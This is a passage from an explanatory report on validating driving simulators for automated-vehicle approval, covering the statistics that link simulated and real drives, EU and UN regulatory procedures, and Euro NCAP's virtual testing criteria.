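Using 138 intersection events with both road and simulated data, plus 781 additional simulated events, Luo and colleagues estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 road events alone would have allowed. The correlation between simulated and real values was 0.995, but this was for a distance, which can be measured on every drive. The correlation was only 0.43 when they used replay-style simulation to predict how often the time to collision fell below one second in interactive simulation. At that correlation, even unlimited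 replay-style simulation would make each interactive run worth only about 1.2 interactive runs alone. For a walking robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.07, and the benefit almost disappeared. The correlation rose to 0.62 after they trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed.

Crash rates are even harder to estimate this way. At a collision rate of 0.0069, 138 paired drives would contain about one collision, too few to estimate a correlation. The simulator would also have to reproduce the same crashes, not just the same number. If 1 percent of drives end in a crash on the road and 1 percent do in the simulator, but only half of the crashes occur in the same drives, the correlation is about 0.5 and simulation reduces the variance by only a quarter. A strong crash-rate estimate from this method therefore depends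 on good evidence for the failure claim.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, to get valid confidence intervals from a few paired robot trials and many simulated ones. It too relies on the paired trials to correct the simulator's bias.

#### Measuring the correlation again

A correlation measured in dry weather may not hold in rain. Suppose it falls from 0.9 to 0.3 because the simulator leaves out spray. If the team collects new paired drives and re-estimates β, the variance will be 91 percent of the road-only value, so simulation will hardly help. If the team keeps its old β of 0.9, the variance will rise to 127 percent (assuming that road and simulated results vary equally), and road data alone would give a more precise estimate. If it also uses the old correlation to calculate the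 variance, it will report 19 percent, and the true margin of error will be 2.6 times the reported one.

Combining old pairs of real and simulated drives with new simulated drives can bias the estimate, because the simulator's errors may no longer cancel out. If the simulator underestimates a distance by one metre in dry weather and overestimates it by two metres in rain, a correction based on dry drives would make the estimate for rain three metres too high. Luo and colleagues assume that all the drives, real and simulated, come from the conditions of interest, but they note that test drives often concentrate on unusual or dangerous situations. Changing the driving policy can also alter the correlation between real and simulated results, so a team needs new pairs after a major update or a change in conditions.

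### Do billions of simulated miles prove anything?

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects simulated mileage as proof of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (Xiao, 2026), an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai, he responds to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argues that such a number means nothing unless the company links it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests include every possible dangerous situation. They have such criteria for conventional software but not for automated cars. Sifakis advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing its own robotaxi, but his argument doesn't depend on that role.

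The statistics support the first part of the objection. By the rule of three, 10 billion independent miles without a crash would put the upper limit on the crash rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below even the human death rate. Sampling error would be negligible, so nearly all the remaining doubt would concern the simulator. If the claim of no crashes covers every kind of crash, the simulated traffic is probably too easy. At the Michigan rate, human drivers would crash about 30,000 times in that distance, and even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit from behind.

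The scenario-based testing in Liu and colleagues' *Part I* offers a partial answer to the second part, although it was not written as a reply to Sifakis. The paper includes a rule for deciding when tests have covered a scenario. For a car that cuts in ahead, they describe each test by the gap and the difference in speed. If the tested car passes, they assume it would probably also pass a range of similar tests, and they make that range narrower for more dangerous cases. They add tests until these ranges cover the scenario with the desired confidence. They also run a second test in accelerated random traffic to look for dangers that nobody listed.

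Autoware passed 6 of 14 such scenario tests. It failed the one for unprotected left turns, where it collided in only 2.6 percent of runs, so 20 runs chosen at random would have included no collision about 60 percent of the time.

The coverage rule still assumes that similar tests have similar results. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero without measuring it. Their own random traffic test produced a counterexample. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle was in a very specific position relative to it, so a scenario test with slightly different positions would have passed. The developers fixed this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, but random traffic can't show that no similar faults remain. The 14 scenarios also represent crash types that account for only 63.3 percent of crashes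 in the local county.

Sifakis's objection is therefore valid against any claim that a car has no dangerous failures left. But a company could estimate a crash rate from a representative sample of road driving without listing every danger, because the dangers would appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road. Simulated miles alone provide neither a complete list of dangers nor their frequencies.

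## What do regulators require before accepting simulated evidence?

In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that its simulator is good enough before it can use simulated tests to get a driverless car approved, however many miles it has simulated. In a credibility assessment, the manufacturer documents how the simulation works and how closely it matches physical tests. The approval authority judges whether the simulation is fit to support an approval.

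The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out this procedure for fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The driving system must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that its overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This requirement is close to a crash-rate claim, but the credibility assessment mainly concerns the failure claim, because it compares simulated results with physical ones and doesn't establish how often each situation occurs on the road.

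### The European procedure

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation to show that a driverless shuttle stops for pedestrians first has to describe its models, their assumptions and their limits. If the simulator has no model of wet roads, simulated runs can't support an approval for driving in rain. The manufacturer also has to justify how large a difference between simulated and real results it will accept, and the regulation gives no figure. Models whose errors could seriously hurt people need the full assessment, while some less critical ones need none.

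The next step is verification, which checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. The manufacturer looks for coding errors, estimates numerical errors and tries enough combinations of inputs to find any that make the simulator behave unrealistically. A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs affect the results most. For the shuttle, a small change in road grip might affect the stopping distance much more than a small change in weight.

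Validation compares the simulation with reality and can use measures such as detection rates, speeds over time and the moment when the vehicle brakes. The manufacturer chooses the test scenarios and the threshold for agreement. It may validate the sensor, vehicle and traffic models separately, so it could skip validating the whole simulation. This is a weakness because errors in the individual models don't show which test results will be wrong. In the model-car experiment, a 30 percent error in distance travelled caused no failures by itself, while unrealistically clean depth data hid four failures.

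The regulation also requires validating the simulator in enough scenarios that it will perform the same way in others. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. For example, the model-car simulator was too strict in one room and too lenient in another.

The manufacturer then estimates how far the simulated results could be from the real ones. Suppose the shuttle travels at 10 metres per second, and its measured braking varies between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared. A simulation that uses 5 gives a braking distance of 10 metres, but the real distance could be 11.1. If the simulation also leaves out a brake delay of a tenth of a second, the real distance could be 12.1 metres. A shuttle that stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian in simulation could therefore hit them in reality. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect such uncertainty, but the manufacturer decides how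 large they should be.

The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced approval data and trace each result to its version and settings. If a model contains random elements, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. It must also document the training of anyone who validates or uses the simulator. The regulation is unclear about who makes the final decision on whether these people are competent. It states that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" with the manufacturer's. Read literally, this forbids the authority from deferring to the manufacturer, but the drafters may have meant that the authority can't overrule the manufacturer.

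All the evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority assesses. The authority may also choose to carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool.

### Driver assistance

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) includes an assessment similar to the EU's for systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. The regulation has applied since 22 September 2024 and comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules. Annex 5 contains principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains (sets of linked simulation programs). Simulation can't replace the other checks, which include an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring after sale.

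The wording of each requirement affects what a simulated failure proves. In Regulation 171, "shall" marks what the system must always do, while "shall aim to" marks what it should generally do but may sometimes fail to do. A single failed run can show that a system breaks a "shall" requirement, if the failure would also occur in reality. For a "shall aim to" requirement, the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on how many failures are acceptable.

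### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. The two sets are meant to have the same technical requirements, but they differ in legal status.

The forum established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June. Twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations. Each participating country still has to put the rules into its own law.

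UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an older agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March, said they depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

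According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to combine simulation with bench tests and real driving, document uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. A simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk, but the draft sets no minimum accuracy. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit from stricter demands on simulation. The final text also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

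Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission has proposed guidance that would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope (GlobalAutoRegs). SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed stating that their purpose is to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests (GlobalAutoRegs). However, if an authority repeats a scenario in the manufacturer's own simulator, it can confirm only that the manufacturer reported the result correctly, because a simulator that makes the system look safer than it is will do so in both tests.

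The manufacturer has to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to backup components or stopping. Another SAE proposal for the guidance explains that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and follow traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over (GlobalAutoRegs). The hardest questions still open are what a car must do after such a stop and what might be required when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The United Kingdom submitted papers on both in September and October (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The Cruise dragging incident and the Waymo cars that stalled during the San Francisco power cut show why these questions matter.

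Governments also want to use simulation for other vehicle regulations. At a workshop France organised on 7 May 2026, most participants supported starting from the text on automated driving. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. Virtual testing was to remain an alternative to physical testing, and France planned another workshop for 25 September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)). The unresolved points determine how far a simulated pass can be trusted.

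### After approval

Monitoring on the road can reveal that a simulator overstated a system's safety. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and certain other problems, such as a failure to reach a safe stop, within a month. Every year, they must also show that the system's performance on the road is consistent with its pre-approval assessment.

Such a report can test claims about minor collisions and failed fallbacks much better than claims about deaths. EU small-series rules allow up to 1,500 new driverless vehicles of one type a year. If each drove 50,000 kilometres in a year, together they would cover 75 million kilometres. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about half a death over that distance, so a year without one would be little evidence of safety. Minor collisions and failed fallbacks are more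 common, so a year's data could reveal problems with them.

Near misses can also provide earlier warnings. The European Commission tested several danger measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. With that score, a randomly chosen crash would rank as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. This result does not show that a fleet with fewer short gaps will have fewer crashes.

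The UN rules also require camera recordings from seven seconds before certain events to seven seconds after them. Engineers could use these recordings to rebuild a real failure in the simulator and see whether the simulated car fails too. This would provide direct evidence for the failure claim, and such evidence is otherwise hard to collect.

#### Changes to the software

Software can change in both the simulator and the car. For the simulator, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), requires the manufacturer to tell the approval authority about any change to a simulation model or its software that is likely to invalidate the validation. The authority may then require a new validation.

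The EU regulation uses an identification number for the car software that is relevant to the approval. The number identifies the approved software but can't show whether a new version drives differently. Even a routine update can introduce a fault, such as the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release.

The UN has not yet settled the thresholds for treating an update as significant, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and control of changes, instead of approving each new model (GlobalAutoRegs). This would make frequent updates practical, but the authority would depend on the company's own tests to detect dangerous updates.

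### China and the United States

China is preparing stricter national rules. In January 2026, its representative said that a national regulation, apparently the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, was based on the draft UN text, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). In June, China said it was willing to implement the global regulation.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to accept simulated evidence before a car goes on sale. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country in the global agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of a new regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. The American vote in June therefore did not change the rules for American manufacturers. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include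 chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The public can comment until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs), so final guidance is unlikely before then.

### Would a merge-v0 test pass?

Suppose a manufacturer submitted Tomashevskiy's CPSS test in merge-v0 under the EU procedure.

| Requirement | The test in merge-v0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the purpose and limits | The purpose is clear, but the traffic doesn't represent any stated set of real roads | Partly met |
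| Verify the code | Traffic cars fail to detect some neighbours | Not met, though merge-v1 corrects this fault |
| Estimate numerical errors | The car moves 2 metres per time step; shorter steps would show whether this matters | Easy to meet |
| Validate against physical tests | None | Not met |
| Characterise uncertainty | Readers don't know the number of runs or seeds | Not met |
| Control versions | The simulator's code is public and merge-v0 stays unchanged, but some published figures conflict | Partly met |
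| Document staff competence | This depends on the organisation, not the test | Easy to meet |
| Let the authority repeat the test | It can rerun the simulation but has no vehicle to compare it with | Partly met |

The test would fail as evidence about a real car. This doesn't undermine the claim about the mechanism, since Tomashevskiy wasn't seeking approval. A manufacturer could also use merge-v0 to choose between early designs, as long as it later collected better evidence for the one it chose.

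Even a manufacturer that fixed every failure in the table would find that the rules leave three problems open.

The EU regulation lists interaction between road users among the models that a manufacturer may validate. It doesn't explain how to show that simulated drivers respond to the car as real ones would, or that their behaviour changes as often as it does on the road. It defines both closed-loop and open-loop testing but doesn't specify which is required for counting collisions. A manufacturer could therefore validate its simulated traffic against recordings and still have drivers who react unrealistically when the car brakes.

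Similarly, a perception error model can match the real detection rate, which the regulation mentions as a possible measure of agreement, and still leave out the long detection gaps that cause crashes. An authority that knows this can ask how long the gaps are, but the credibility rules don't require it to.

Policies that keep learning on the road fit these rules worst, because the authority approves a specific version of the software and learning soon changes it. A manufacturer could freeze the policy between approved updates, but then the car wouldn't adapt to changing conditions. Japan has asked for a discussion of a related problem with end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to explain and reproduce. If engineers can't reproduce a failure, they can't easily tell whether an update has fixed it.

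### Methods or numbers?

Supporters of the present approach argue that no single accuracy limit would suit every system. An error of 20 centimetres may not matter on an empty motorway but could cause a collision in a car park. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, welcomes rules that don't depend on a particular technology or use. London adds that toolchains are difficult to compare because a simulator's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it. The model-car results support the argument against a single limit, since a strict limit on motion error would have rejected the simulator for a fault that caused no failures.

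The opposing argument is that without numerical limits, an approval certifies the manufacturer's process and not the result. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, the tolerance and the safety margins, and a well-documented simulator can still be wrong. Two manufacturers could submit equally inaccurate simulators, and the one that chose the looser tolerance would pass. Because countries recognise each other's approvals under Regulation 185, a lenient decision in one country could put the car on the road in many others. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA treats the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

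Numerical limits on simulation error are possible for narrow tasks. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings but doesn't approve them, lets manufacturers predict some results by simulation. Its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) allows the simulated and real impact speeds to differ by up to 1 metre per second. In most emergency braking tests, the time to collision when the car starts to brake may differ by up to 0.2 seconds. Both limits are provisional. At least 75 percent of the physical check tests in each group must meet the criteria.

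These criteria can miss important errors. If a group has four check tests, a simulator that meets the criteria in only 60 percent of all possible tests would still pass nearly half the time. In the harder "extended range" of tests, Euro NCAP compares only the pattern of acceleration, after shifting the simulated run so that braking starts at the same moment as in the real one. A simulated car that brakes half a second too early could therefore score well, although at 50 km/h it would have almost 7 metres more room to stop than the real car. Manufacturers may also assume perfect perception, so the criteria don't cover the kind of error that caused the model car's failures.

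The most useful part of Euro NCAP's procedure is probably that the manufacturer submits its predictions before Euro NCAP randomly chooses which ones to test physically. The manufacturer therefore can't tune its simulator to the chosen tests. Approval authorities could do the same without prescribing any simulation method. Each manufacturer would commit to its tolerance and predictions in advance, and the authority would then choose the physical tests, including some in rain or dense traffic with the car's real sensors.
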